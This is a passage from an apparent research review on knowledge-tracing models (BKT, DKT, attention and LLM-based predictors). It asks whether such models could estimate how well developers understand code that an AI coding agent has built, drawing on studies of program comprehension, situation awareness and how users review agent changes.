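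Without the "forgetting" parameter, BKT has trouble accounting for a run of errors by a student who seemed to have learned the skill. With it, the model can give more weight to recent answers, whatever caused them. The parameter's large effect therefore doesn't mean that students were forgetting mathematics between one exercise and the next, and this is another parameter whose name may not describe what it measures.

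Khajah and colleagues concluded that DKT's success came from its flexibility rather than from a deeper representation of knowledge. That flexibility is still useful because DKT's designers didn't have to work out in advance which regularities mattered, whereas extending BKT required a separate solution for each one. But it is hard to tell what DKT's network has learned, while a person can inspect and question an extended BKT model's estimates of a student's ability or a skill's forgetting rate.

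Other work supports the view that simpler models can compete. *Back to the Basics* (2016) reports that extensions of item response theory outperformed neural networks. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, predicts an answer from the difference between a student's ability and a question's difficulty. Vie and Kashima (2023), in *Deep Knowledge Tracing is an implicit dynamic multidimensional item response theory model*, kept DKT's way of summarising the history but replaced the part that turns the summary into predictions with a simpler one, which predicted answers better, sometimes with fewer parameters.

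Small datasets are a particular problem for flexible networks, which can fit chance patterns in the training data. In *RegKT* (2025), Girard, Pinto and colleagues trained DKT on a subset of the ASSISTments data with about 2,675 students and got an AUC of 0.741. Adding a loss term that tied the network's memory to a simple estimate of each student's overall ability raised the AUC to 0.772. A first dataset of agent sessions would probably be smaller than this, which favours BKT with a few extensions. The most promising extension is an estimate of each user's overall ability, since a developer who has understood the rest of the payment code will probably understand the timeout handling too.

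### What DKT leaves out

DKT predicts answers but doesn't separately estimate what the student knows. The worked example for BKT ended with a 0.90 probability that the student knew the rule and a 0.83 probability of a correct answer. DKT would produce only the second. A prediction of 0.83 might describe a student who knows the material but sometimes slips, or one who doesn't know it but has an easy question.

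If the labels refer to individual exercises, DKT also gives no overall figure for a skill. *Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing* (2019) therefore averages the predictions for all the exercises a student answered from each skill, and uses the averages to predict performance outside the tutor. The average is easy to compute, but it is still a forecast of right answers and depends on which exercises the student received.

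DKT also doesn't indicate how much evidence supports its predictions. It can give the same 0.5 chance of a correct answer to a student with only a few recorded answers and to one with a long mixed record, even though a few more answers should usually change the first estimate more. Christie, Cook and Rafferty (2024), in *Uncertainty-preserving deep knowledge tracing with state-space models*, call the uncertainty that more observations would reduce *epistemic uncertainty*. If an agent has little evidence about a developer's grasp of the timeout handling, asking a question might settle whether they understand it, whereas a long mixed record suggests that they understand it only partly.

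In *Addressing Two Problems in Deep Knowledge Tracing via Prediction-Consistent Regularization*, Yeung and Yeung (2018) found that DKT sometimes lowered its prediction for a skill after a right answer and raised it after a wrong one. One student's predicted chance of ordering decimals correctly rose just after the student had failed to do so. Predictions for several skills also jumped up and down while the student was practising only two of them.

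Yeung and Yeung attribute the reversals to the training loss, which scores only the prediction for the next exercise. If students who fail at ordering decimals often try ordering fractions next and fail at that too, the network learns to lower its prediction for fractions after a failure on decimals. The loss does not penalise it for also raising its prediction for decimals.

Yeung and Yeung checked the data and found that failures at decimals and fractions predict each other about equally well. Of the students who got decimals wrong and then attempted fractions, 82% got fractions wrong. In the opposite order, the figure was 80%. The odd prediction therefore can't be defended by supposing that decimals are a prerequisite for fractions, in which case failing at decimals would be stronger evidence about fractions than the reverse.

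Their repair adds three penalties to the loss. One applies when the new prediction disagrees with the answer the student has just given, and the other two grow with the size of the changes between consecutive sets of predictions. The penalties made the predictions more consistent without making them less accurate for the next answer. Smoothing assumes that knowledge changes gradually, which is more plausible for a student in a mathematics course than for a user whose code an agent may rewrite in a minute.

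### Attention and uncertainty

Newer tracers often replace the recurrent network with *attention*, the mechanism behind today's language models. An attention model keeps past answers separate instead of combining them into one memory. It compares the next exercise with each earlier one, gives more weight to those that seem relevant, and predicts from the weighted record. An answer from two hours ago can therefore count as much as one from the last minute. Two well-known examples are SAKT and SAINT. Attention has also been proposed as a remedy for erratic predictions, but it doesn't by itself provide a level of knowledge or a measure of uncertainty.

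Christie and colleagues built a tracer, Dynamic LENS, that tracks uncertainty. It represents a student's skills as a bell-shaped distribution over possible values, which is wider when there is less evidence. Before each new set of answers, the model forecasts how the student may have changed, which usually widens the distribution. It then converts each answer into its own distribution and combines these with the forecast by Bayes' rule, which narrows the estimate. In one simulated student's record, the uncertainty stopped shrinking after about 40 answers. By then, older answers added little information about the student's present knowledge, and each forecast added some uncertainty back.

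Dynamic LENS predicted answers better than BKT and slightly worse than DKT and SAINT. The test data were about 49 million answers from 157,338 American schoolchildren who took a mathematics test six times over two years.

Cook, Zerouali and colleagues (2026), in *UNVaMP*, go further by making the distribution readable. One version of their model has a separate proficiency for each skill, with its own mean and variance, and predicts an answer with a formula from item response theory:

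Chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−(proficiency + easiness of the question)))

If a question needs several skills, the formula adds up the proficiencies. A neural network still computes how each answer changes them, so a teacher can read the current estimate but can't easily see why it changed. Training also penalises large changes from one estimate to the next. On ASSISTments data from 2017, a small penalty reduced how much the proficiencies changed on average by about 90%, and the AUC hardly changed. The strongest penalty reduced the AUC from 0.736 to 0.703.

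The table gives the AUCs from their comparison of several kinds of tracer. The logistic regression uses features that researchers designed by hand from findings about learning and memory.

| Dataset and number of students | BKT | SAINT | Logistic regression | UNVaMP, readable | UNVaMP, fully neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics exercises, 478 | 0.724 | 0.673 | 0.846 | 0.821 | 0.833 |
| ASSISTments 2017, 1,561 | 0.635 | 0.698 | 0.732 | 0.730 | 0.743 |
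| English test preparation, 18,326 | 0.668 | 0.748 | 0.761 | 0.762 | 0.767 |
| School mathematics, 107,169 | 0.654 | 0.868 | 0.810 | 0.844 | 0.867 |

SAINT did about as well as the fully neural UNVaMP on the largest dataset, but on the smallest it did worse than every other model, including plain BKT. The readable version of UNVaMP scored 0.005 to 0.023 lower than the fully neural one, so a model can state a level of proficiency without losing much accuracy. BKT did poorly overall, but Cook and colleagues describe only the standard four-parameter form, without the extensions that Khajah and colleagues had used to match deep knowledge tracing.

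The uncertainty figures need more caution, because Cook and colleagues warn that theirs aren't calibrated, meaning that ranges the model gives as 90% likely may not contain the true value 90% of the time. In simulations, the uncertainty fell faster than the actual error over the first 20 to 30 answers, which suggests the model was overconfident early on. An agent user might not provide 20 scorable answers about the whole billing service, let alone about timeouts. With so few answers, the figures could help rank components by how much evidence there is for each, but they couldn't support a statement such as "90% certain".

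### Language models predicting students' answers

A large language model might not need any data from earlier students. It can predict a student's answer to a question it has never encountered from the question's text and the student's previous answers. Language models can also interpret what people write in their own words, but predicting scored answers allows a direct comparison with ordinary tracers.

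Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate*, using data from an online mathematics platform. They trained the tracers on 12,800 students and tested all the models on 1,600 others. They gave every model at least ten earlier answers before each prediction and required the language models to reply with a single word.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
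| SAKT | 72.7% |
| DKT | 71.8% |
| Llama-1B, trained on student records | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 66.5% |
| Baseline from each question's average success rate | 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 58.6% |
| Llama-1B, prompted | 33.5% |

The tracers have fewer than a million parameters, while the language models have a billion or more. None of the prompted models beat the baseline, which ignores the individual student. A program that always predicted "right" would also have scored 66.5%, because that is the share of right answers in the test data.

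Accuracy makes some of the prompted models look worse than they are. The study also reports an F1 score, which gives equal weight to how well a model identifies right and wrong answers. Always predicting "right" would score 0.40. Gemini scored 0.53, GPT-4o-mini 0.58 and DKT 0.65, so the prompted models picked up some information about which students would answer wrong. Llama-1B, which had the lowest accuracy at 33.5%, often failed to follow the required format, and its scores are exactly those of a model that always predicts "wrong". Its result is therefore evidence of how well it follows instructions rather than how well it judges students.

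Bhattacharyya and colleagues also emphasise cost, which matters less for agent sessions. Four million predictions cost about $2,300 with GPT-4o-mini and under $2 with the tracers. Even the higher figure is less than a tenth of a cent per prediction, which is trivial next to the cost of an agent working for hours.

*Foundational ASSIST* (2026), by Worden, Heffernan and colleagues, reports a second test, which gave the models much more to read. The dataset published with it contains 1.7 million answers from 5,000 ASSISTments students, including the full text of the questions and what the students wrote. Four open-weight models each made about 27,000 predictions, with at least 50 earlier answers as context. Always predicting "right" would have been correct 51.3% of the time.

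| Model | Accuracy overall | When the student was right | When the student was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 56.2% | 68.2% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking | 55.8% | 63.6% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Instruct | 54.0% | 56.5% | 51.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52.3% | 85.4% | 12.6% |

Three of the four models missed more than half of the wrong answers, and Llama missed almost seven in eight. Software that used Llama's predictions to decide when a developer needed an explanation would rarely offer one. Giving the models 400 earlier answers instead of 50 didn't help, and AUCs stayed between 0.5 and 0.6. The models were even worse at predicting the exact wrong answer a student would write, succeeding in at most 13.5% of cases.

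The test was harder than ordinary tracing, however. Worden and colleagues usually took one problem the student got right and one the student got wrong from each run of ten. This balances the sample, but it makes a student's general success rate, one of the regularities tracers use, nearly useless for prediction. ASSISTments also counted a correct entry as wrong if the student had asked for a hint, so the models had to predict hint requests too. The study compares the language models with a trivial baseline, not a trained tracer, so it doesn't show how well any method could have done on this sample.

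A tracer also needs probabilities, which a one-word reply doesn't provide. *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (2025), which compares Llama 3 8B with DKT, describes one way to obtain them. The language model may answer only 0 or 1, and the software calculates the probability from the scores the model assigns internally to those two options. The study doesn't ask the model to write out a percentage because such figures can be inconsistent. Many commercial services don't expose the internal scores, so this method isn't always available.

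None of these models was among the strongest of 2026. In *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring*, Karbasi (2026) reports a later, still preliminary test that required a written chain of reasoning with each predicted probability. The predictions separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance, and a teacher could check the reasoning for obvious mistakes.

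Karbasi also prepared data for DKT by grouping questions by the similarity of their text instead of by the existing skill labels. This improved DKT's predictions on two ASSISTments datasets and worsened them on a third. Grouping by text could help draft a list of components for a new system, but someone would still have to check that similarly worded questions required similar knowledge.

Today's best models may predict students' answers better, but their skill at mathematics doesn't guarantee it. Worden and colleagues point out that solving a problem differs from predicting how a particular student will solve it, and they suspect that training on correct reasoning makes models too optimistic about students. Bhattacharyya and colleagues' results suggest that training on relevant records matters more than model size. After training on other students' answers, the one-billion-parameter Llama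 outperformed every larger model that was only prompted. A billing service that an agent is still building has no earlier users whose answers could be used for such training.

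## What the user of an agent would have to understand

In an algebra tutor, a student has learned the lesson when they can apply every rule on the tutor's list. Understanding the billing service could mean several things for a developer. The first premise requires that understanding divide into units, and whether it does depends on which of these meanings a tracing model is supposed to estimate.

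### Five kinds of understanding

The table gives a test for each kind, using the billing example.

| Kind | What it is | A test that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| General skill | Knowledge that applies to any system of this type | Without seeing the code, explain how to retry a payment safely when no reply has arrived |
| Product understanding | Being able to say what the agent has built and how it behaves | Predict how often the new service will charge a customer if the first request times out |
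| Process understanding | Being able to say what the agent did and why | Name the approaches to timeouts that the agent tried, and explain why it kept this one |
| Current awareness | Knowing what the agent is doing now, what is pending and what could go wrong next | With the screen hidden, name the command that is running and the damage if it stops halfway |
| Feeling of understanding | The person's own opinion of how well they understand | Estimate your chance of passing the other four tests |

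Tutoring systems trace general skill, which lasts for years and is the same for everyone, so software can gather evidence about it from many people. Product understanding, process understanding and current awareness instead concern a single system, which may be less than a day old.

A developer needs product understanding, process understanding and current awareness at different moments. Product understanding helps the developer catch the agent's errors. With process understanding, a developer who takes over from the agent can avoid repeating an approach it has already abandoned. Current awareness lets the developer stop a harmful command in time.

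The feeling of understanding is a belief about the other four. People use it to decide whether to keep reading, but it can mislead them. In *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension*, Letovsky and Soloway (1986) filmed six professional programmers adding a feature to a database program of about 300 lines. One line in the code for deleting a record set a pointer to zero, and four of the six visibly reacted to it. One was so confused that he followed the pointer through the program until he found that the zero switched off a shortcut in the search routine. Another, more experienced, confidently explained the line at once from the documentation, where zero meant that no record existed. His explanation was plausible but wrong, and his version of the program ran unnecessary searches. Explanations from an AI system don't reliably prevent this kind of mistake. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to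 Leave* cites a finding that verbose reasoning traces can leave people's self-assessments uncalibrated.

### How programmers understand code

Product understanding has parts of its own. Pennington (1986), in *Expert Programmer Comprehension of Computer Programs*, distinguishes four ways to describe the same program, each of which leaves out something the others make plain. For the timeout handling, they would be:

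- *Function*: the code prevents customers from paying twice.
- *Data flow*: the key comes from the order record, and every request for that order carries it.
- *Control flow*: the service saves the key, sends the request, waits ten seconds and tries again.
- *Conditions and actions*: if there is no reply, retry; if the bank refuses the card, stop.

In Pennington's first study, 80 professional programmers read eight short programs and answered six questions about each. They answered questions about control flow faster and more accurately than questions about data flow or function. The best quarter stood out for their answers about function.

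For the second study, Pennington invited back 40 programmers from the top and bottom quarters to study a 200-line program and then modify it. After studying it, they again knew the control flow best. After modifying it, they knew more about function and data flow, and apparently less about control flow. The extra time may have contributed, but the shift was larger among programmers who had to think aloud as they worked, so Pennington attributed it partly to the task. If people learn what a program is for partly by changing it, agent users miss that part of the learning because the agent makes the changes for them.

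The program in the second study allocated cables to spaces in a building. The best readers kept switching between thinking about the code and thinking about the building. They checked whether the procedures they had worked out made sense for cables, and they looked in the code for evidence of their theories about the cables. The weakest readers focused on only one of the two. Some followed the code line by line without asking what it was for, while others jumped from a variable name to an explanation about the building, occasionally a far-fetched one.

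Someone who reads only an agent's summaries is like the readers who focused on the building, except that the agent supplies the story. A good test of product understanding would therefore make the developer connect what the code does with what happens outside it. For example, if a customer presses "Pay" and the connection drops, which requests does the service send, and what appears on the customer's bank statement?

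### Awareness of what the agent is doing

Researchers have studied current awareness for longer in pilots and other operators of complex machines, and they call it *situation awareness*. Mica Endsley, an engineer who shaped the field, divides it into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and predicting what will happen next.

Suppose the agent starts a migration, a script that moves the stored payment records into a new format. At the first level, the developer notices the script is running. At the second, they realise it is rewriting the table where the live service looks up its keys. At the third, they foresee that a retry in the next few minutes may find no key and charge a customer twice. Researchers often test all three levels by pausing a simulation and asking the operator questions.

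Agent users can already fail at the first level. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 62.6% of survey respondents expressed doubt about actions that agents claimed to be taking. A main agent can start sub-agents to handle parts of a task, and one interviewee said of their work, "honestly, you can't really perceive that". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that the volume of material often exceeds what a user can follow in real time. Older research on automation suggests that the problem may grow as agents improve. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), more automation improves routine performance and often reduces workload, but it also lowers situation awareness and makes people worse at recovering when the automation fails.

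Knowledge tracing is poorly suited to current awareness. Each new action by the agent makes the user's old answer obsolete, so there is no lasting state to estimate from a series of answers. Knowing at 2:10 that the tests were running doesn't tell a developer whether they are still running at 2:30. The exception is projection, which draws on product understanding and general skill. Foreseeing the double charge requires knowing where the service looks up its keys, and a model could trace that knowledge.

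### Four hard cases

An expert in payment systems who hasn't read the new code has general skill without product understanding. Ordinary questions may not reveal this, because the expert can work out what a competent engineer would have built. Suppose developers who have read the timeout code answer a question about it correctly 95% of the time, and experts who haven't read it do so 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio for a right answer is then 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, so a right answer is very weak evidence that the expert has read the code. On a question about a point where the service departs from normal practice, the experts' success rate might drop to 10%, which would raise the ratio to 9.5. A single guess rate for the whole component would therefore be misleading. An agent is also likely to make mistakes at these unusual points, so questions about them are more useful for catching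 errors.

A novice can repeat the agent's summary without understanding it, so testing their understanding takes questions that go beyond the summary. If the summary says that the service "uses unique keys to prevent duplicate charges", a novice can repeat that when asked what the keys are for. But it wouldn't help them work out whether a customer who gave up after the timeout, reloaded the page and placed the order again would be charged twice. That depends on whether the key belongs to the order or to the page visit, which isn't in the summary.

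The third developer can explain the whole design but doesn't know that the migration is running. They restart the database to fix a slow query and interrupt the migration halfway. A model that traced product understanding would correctly have given this developer high estimates throughout. Software meant to prevent such accidents would have to track current awareness separately, or simply display a warning that the migration is running.

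A fourth developer doesn't know how many decimal places the service uses for each currency, and has decided not to find out, because a test compares every currency with the provider's published list. A low estimate for this component would be accurate, but acting on it would waste the developer's time. They do need to know which behaviours the tests cover. If they also know that the simulated provider in the tests always replies, they know that the timeout handling is untested and that they should read it themselves. The list of components should therefore contain what this developer needs to understand for their part in the work, which is much less than everything the agent built.

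### Ten developers, measured three ways

The strongest evidence that people can finish work without understanding it would be a record of both their work and their understanding. *Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026) reports such a record, collected in March 2026 from ten developers with an average of 6.5 years' professional experience. They used GitHub Copilot, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, to add a form for creating tournaments to a golf application of about 67,000 lines of code, which none of them had seen before. They had up to two hours and 15 minutes for six tasks, with 136 automated tests in total, and had to pass all the tests for one task before starting the next.

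Qiao and colleagues kept separate records of what the developers asked, did and could explain. They sorted 380 prompts by content and purpose. They divided the screen recordings into 14 activities, such as reading code or watching the agent work, and counted events such as approvals. They interviewed the developers after each task to learn what they could explain.

The interview had two main questions. One was about how the developer had worked with Copilot, and answers were scored from 0 to 3. An answer that only listed actions scored 1, and a full account of the approach, the reasons for decisions and the outcome scored 3. This question comes close to measuring process understanding, although it covers the developer's decisions as well as the agent's. The other question was about how the solution worked, and answers were scored from 0 to 4 by comparison with the code the developer had submitted.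 An answer that got a central mechanism wrong, such as what triggers a behaviour, scored 1. Three language models graded every answer, and the majority grade was used. The total, out of 14, was the sum of both scores for the first two tasks.

Qiao and colleagues then split the developers at the median on each measure. Eight were in the same half on both measures. The other two, P06 and P08, were in the upper half on only one.

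| Developers | Tests passed, of 136 | Understanding, of 14 | Session time spent watching the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four high on both | 104.5 | 10.8 | 24.7% |
| P06 | 112 | 0 | 11.7% |
| P08 | 31 | 10 | 38.0% |
| Four low on both | 43.5 | 8.5 | 11.3% |

One developer, P06, told the interviewer, "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files." P06 also delegated the checking to the agent, with 29.5% of their prompts asking it to verify its work, compared with 6.5% for another developer, P08. The five developers with higher understanding scores spent 16 percentage points more of the session watching the agent than the other five, but they did not read more code. The four who were high on both measures spent 1.5% of their time viewing code, while the four who were low on both spent 7.7%, mostly because of one person.

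P06 is a clear case of success without understanding, but P08 is a weaker case of the reverse. P08's score of 10 was only half a point above the median and 1.5 above the average of the group that was low on both. Apart from P06, the groups' averages all lie within 2.3 points of one another. P06's score of zero means that P06 gave no identifiable account of any action on either task, but this developer spent 17.5% of the session writing prompts and must have known something about what they had asked for. Qiao and colleagues point out that the grades measure what people showed in their answers, which may be less than they knew.

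The understanding scores cover two tasks, while the test counts cover all six. The total score combines the two questions, so it doesn't show how often process and product understanding differ. A study of ten people can't estimate how common developers like P06 are, but one such developer is enough to show that software can't infer understanding from passing tests.

### How tutors correct their lists

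Product understanding is the most promising kind to trace, since it lasts longer than current awareness and is specific to what the agent built. To trace it, software would need a list of the components of that understanding. Even the experts who write such lists for tutoring systems often get them wrong at first, and students' errors show where the mistakes are.

Corbett and colleagues give an example from the Algebra II tutor. Students had to write an expression for the height of an object moving vertically, such as −16x² + 640x for a cannonball fired upwards. The tutor treated this as one rule. If one rule was enough, the error rate should have fallen with each problem. Among 34 students, it fell over the first three problems and then jumped at the fourth. In the first three, the object started at ground level, so the expression had only two terms. From the fourth, it started higher up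 and students had to add a constant, so the tutor needed two rules instead of one.

Students' error rate on another rule, for calculating the height at a given time, zigzagged. Each problem had two such questions, and students made more errors on the first than they had on the second question of the previous problem. They had to remember the method for the first question, but could repeat what they had just done for the second. When Corbett and colleagues fitted BKT to all the answers together, the learning rate was 0.44, compared with 0.22 for the first questions alone. The original list would have doubled the tutor's estimate of how fast students were learning the method.

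The automatic grouping that Khajah and colleagues added to BKT can search for such corrections. It starts from the experts' list and regroups exercises so that accuracy within each group rises with practice as BKT predicts. But both methods need many students attempting the same exercises, since one student's error on the fourth problem would have looked like a slip.

An agent creates the knowledge components of a billing service minutes before the software would have to trace them, and perhaps only one person will be questioned about them during the session, so no learning curve would show that "knows how timeouts work" is really two components, one for a lost request and one for a lost reply. But software could use many developers' answers to correct a list of general skills, such as making retries safe, because those skills come up in many projects.

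Choosing the size of the components is also difficult. *Pattern-based Knowledge Component Extraction from Student Code Using Representation Learning* (2025) describes components in programming courses that range from starting a loop to combining several constructs. A coarse component such as "payments" doesn't show which part the developer has missed. A fine one such as "the service saves the key before it sends the request" is precise, but in four hours the developer may do only one thing that gives evidence of whether they understand it.

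### Could a language model write the list?

Without experts or earlier users, a language model would have to list the components and then decide what each of the developer's actions shows about them.

The evidence on whether language models can list knowledge components is mixed. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Identifying Knowledge Components* (2025) describes using a model to label 646 multiple-choice questions. The model's list predicted students' answers significantly worse than the experts' list, partly because it gave slightly different names to what a teacher would call one component. After similar names were merged, the best version's prediction error was only about 1% higher than the experts', but it still had 428 components, compared with their 101. For a tracing model, the number of components matters more than that difference in error, because the merged list has an average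 of 1.5 questions per component, while the experts' list has more than six.

*Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* (2026) reports a more favourable result for components and exercises written by a language model. Students reached 80% mastery after a median of 7.2 opportunities, close to the 6.5 reported for material written by experts. However, the skills were well-defined and isolated, and the system could write as many exercises for each as it needed, whereas a billing service is not isolated or designed for practice.

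For the second job, *Using LLMs for Knowledge Component-level Correctness Labeling in Open-ended Coding Problems* (Duan, Kankaria and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model can identify which components a student has used correctly. When a student's program fails, the usual practice is to mark every component in it as wrong, even if the student made only one mistake. Duan and colleagues instead gave a model the problem, the student's code and the list of components, and had it judge each component separately. The data were 10,834 programs by 246 students in a beginners' Java course.

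The comparison used a human list of 18 components and a generated list of 20. The table shows how well a smooth practice curve fitted the error rates from each list, where 1 is a perfect fit, and how well each list's labels supported predictions for new students.

| How components received their labels | Curve fit (r²), human list | Curve fit (r²), generated list | AUC, human list | AUC, generated list |
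|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole program right or wrong | 0.253 | 0.269 | 0.529 | 0.532 |
| GPT-4o | 0.381 | 0.291 | 0.616 | 0.627 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 0.386 | 0.417 | 0.665 | 0.676 |

A smooth curve shows only that the labels behave regularly, so comparing them with human labels is a better test of whether they are correct. Two of the researchers labelled 80 programs without seeing the model's labels. They agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.86, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between the humans and GPT-4o was 0.74. A language model can therefore label programs nearly as consistently as a person, at least when the programs are short and written by beginners.

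Three features of the study don't carry over to an agentic session. First, the students wrote the code themselves. In the billing session the agent writes most of it, so labelling the code would measure the agent's skill. The model would have to label the developer's own questions, edits and explanations, which are shorter and less regular. Second, the generated list came from a varied sample of correct solutions to each problem, but the billing service has only one implementation. Third, one version of the method used each student's last attempt to decide which components to look for in the first. Software that has to make an estimate during the session can't do this, because the last attempt hasn't happened yet.

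Knowledge tracing also requires correct answers to compare with the user's. A tutoring system can solve the algebra problems it sets, but an agent may be wrong about the code it has written. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel, 2026) found that coding agents remained nearly perfect on most kinds of synthetic task as the programs grew, because they could search and transform the code with tools. Their accuracy fell sharply when they had to merge the shared logic of two similar pieces of code while preserving the differences. They relied too much on names and struggled with differences of a single line. The agents ran on models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and newer models may do better.

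A single line can decide whether the billing service reuses its key or generates a new one. If the agent mistakenly lists reuse as a fact, a developer who has noticed the bug will be marked wrong for the correct answer. For components that concern behaviour, the software can run the service against a simulated provider that doesn't reply and count the charges. It then grades the developer's answer against that result instead of the agent's claim. No such check exists for questions about why the agent chose a design.

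### Parts that interact

Even an accurate list can miss how its entries affect each other. Letovsky and Soloway's programmers had better-than-average documentation for every routine and variable in the database program. One of them was writing a routine to restore deleted records and came across a line that added 1 to a count of changes. He confirmed in the documentation that the variable counted changes, wondered aloud whether restoring a record was a change, guessed that it was, and copied the line. He didn't know that the count was used only in a distant part of the program, to decide at the end of the session whether to save the database. Restoring a record undoes a change, so his routine should have subtracted 1.

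The billing service could have a similar trap. Suppose that each order has its own key, that a nightly job deletes keys older than 24 hours, and that failed payments can wait in a queue for three days. A developer might know all three facts, each harmless alone, but together they mean that a payment retried on the second day gets a new key and may charge the customer again. If a tracing model estimates a 0.9 chance that the developer knows each fact, and the three are independent, the chance that they know all three is only 0.73, and they would still have to combine the facts to see the problem. BKT can't represent that step because it treats each component separately, and DKT would need the records of earlier users.

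The obvious remedy is to treat the interaction as a component with its own question, such as "What happens to a payment that fails on Monday and goes through on Wednesday?" This is difficult because thirty components form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. Most of these don't matter, and software could narrow them down by finding parts of the code that read or change the same stored data, as the cleanup job and the retry queue both do with the keys. This would catch the double charge but miss interactions that depend on events outside the code, such as a bank reversing a payment after the service has recorded it as complete.

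Naur doubted that any written account of a program could be complete. In *Programming as Theory Building*, he describes a group of programmers who took over another group's compiler and had its full text and documentation. The new group was highly motivated, but the original group could instantly see where the new group's proposals went wrong and suggest simple solutions that fitted the existing design. Naur argued that understanding a program includes being able to explain it, answer questions about it and argue about it, and that no list of facts gives a person that ability.

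This is a stronger objection to teaching from a list than to measuring with one. An exam can indicate how well someone knows a subject without covering all of it, if its questions sample what matters. A list for the billing service could likewise consist of ten or twenty consequential behaviours, including a few interactions. The developer would make a prediction about each, and a test run would supply the answer. The first premise is plausible for such a list, but it doesn't extend to the reasons behind the design or to problems nobody thought to include. A developer could get every prediction right and still be unprepared for those.

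## What approvals, edits and reading time reveal

A tracing model needs a list of what the developer should understand and evidence of whether they understand each item. A developer supervising an agent mostly approves changes, scrolls through them and waits. These acts are *passive signals*, things the user does anyway that may be evidence of understanding. Software can record them without interrupting anyone, so they would be the easiest evidence to collect, if they are informative enough.

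A signal's likelihood ratio determines how much it should change the estimate of what a user understands. The ratio was 4.5 for a right answer in the algebra example, and the same calculation applies to a click.

### What an approval is worth

Suppose developers approve 90% of the changes they understand and 80% of those they don't (both figures are invented). An approval then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. If the software starts with an estimate of 0.50 that a developer understands the timeout handling, one approval of a change to that code raises the estimate to 0.53. Ten independent approvals multiply the odds by about 3.2 and raise the estimate to 0.76. Reaching the usual mastery threshold of 0.95 would take 25 independent approvals. One right answer in the algebra example raises the odds about as much as 13 of these approvals.

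On the same figures, declining a change has a ratio of 0.1/0.2, or 0.5, and lowers the estimate from 0.50 to 0.33. The estimate would fall even if the developer declined because the agent was generating a new key for every retry, since the two approval rates average over good and bad changes. Developers who understand the code might approve a change with that error only 30% of the time, while the others still approve it 80% of the time. An approval would then lower the estimate from 0.50 to 0.27. But software that had already detected the error would report it instead of waiting to see who approved the change. At best, it could revise the estimate later, after a failed test exposed the mistake.

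The figure of 0.76 assumes that the ten approvals are independent, meaning that once we know whether the developer understands the code, one approval doesn't help predict the next. Habitual approval violates this assumption. Suppose half of all developers approve everything, and the other half approve 80% of the changes they understand and 60% of those they don't. The overall approval rates are still 90% and 80%, so a single approval still has a likelihood ratio of 1.125. But the chance of ten approvals in a row is 0.554 for developers who understand the code and 0.503 for those who don't. The ratio for all ten is therefore 1.10, which raises the estimate from 0.50 to only 0.52, while a model like BKT, which multiplies the individual ratios, would still give 0.76. Ten approvals in a row are slightly weaker evidence of understanding than one, because an unbroken run mostly indicates that the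 developer approves everything.

### An experiment with 54 students

Real approval rates would have to come from a study that measures both how people review an agent's work and what they understand of it. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, ran such a study with 54 computer science students from two American colleges. Each student had up to 50 minutes to build a web-based variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Half of them, chosen at random, used a coding agent that edited their files and displayed the changes for review. The other half used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to adapt these or write the code themselves. Both systems ran on GPT-4.1, an older model.

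The students didn't know that a test would follow. Each answered 12 questions that a language model had written about their own program, and they could see only the snippets of it included in the questions. They then had 20 minutes to extend their game with a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button, using only the limited chatbot.

The agent users built more accurate games in less time but scored lower on the questions. The table shows the share of correct answers for each type of question.

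| Type of question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Pick out the functions, page elements and style rules in the program | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Tell their own code from an equivalent version | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| State the purpose of a piece of code | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Predict the effect of changing a piece of code | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.84 |

On average, the agent users scored about two questions out of 12 lower than the chatbot users. The gap is widest for recognising one's own code, where guessing would score 0.5. Memory helps with that task, and the chatbot users had typed or adapted the code themselves. The agent users also had more to remember, since their main files averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 for the chatbot users. Stating the purpose of a piece of code is a better test of understanding, and the agent users also did clearly worse on that.

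The groups hardly differed in predicting the effect of a change, which is the measure closest to product understanding. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users still understood how the website behaved. The study is therefore good evidence that people who use an agent know less about their code, but weaker evidence that they can't predict what their program will do.

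On the extension task, the two groups did about equally well. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that starting with a better program raised the agent users' scores by about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while weaker comprehension lowered them by about 0.20. These estimates are less certain than the gap on the questions, because the researchers assigned students to an AI system at random but couldn't assign them a level of comprehension.

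### How the agent users reviewed changes

The software recorded how the 27 agent users dealt with the agent's changes, so their clicks can be compared with their scores. Many students used more than one method and therefore appear in several rows. The last column gives their scores on a web programming quiz they took before the task.

| What the student did | Students | Comprehension | Background quiz |
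|---|---|---|---|
| Sent the next prompt, which accepted the changes automatically | 6 | 0.615 | 0.603 |
| Edited the code by hand or rejected changes | 15 | 0.661 | 0.682 |
| Clicked "Accept all" | 20 | 0.664 | 0.669 |
| Accepted changes file by file | 7 | 0.777 | 0.714 |

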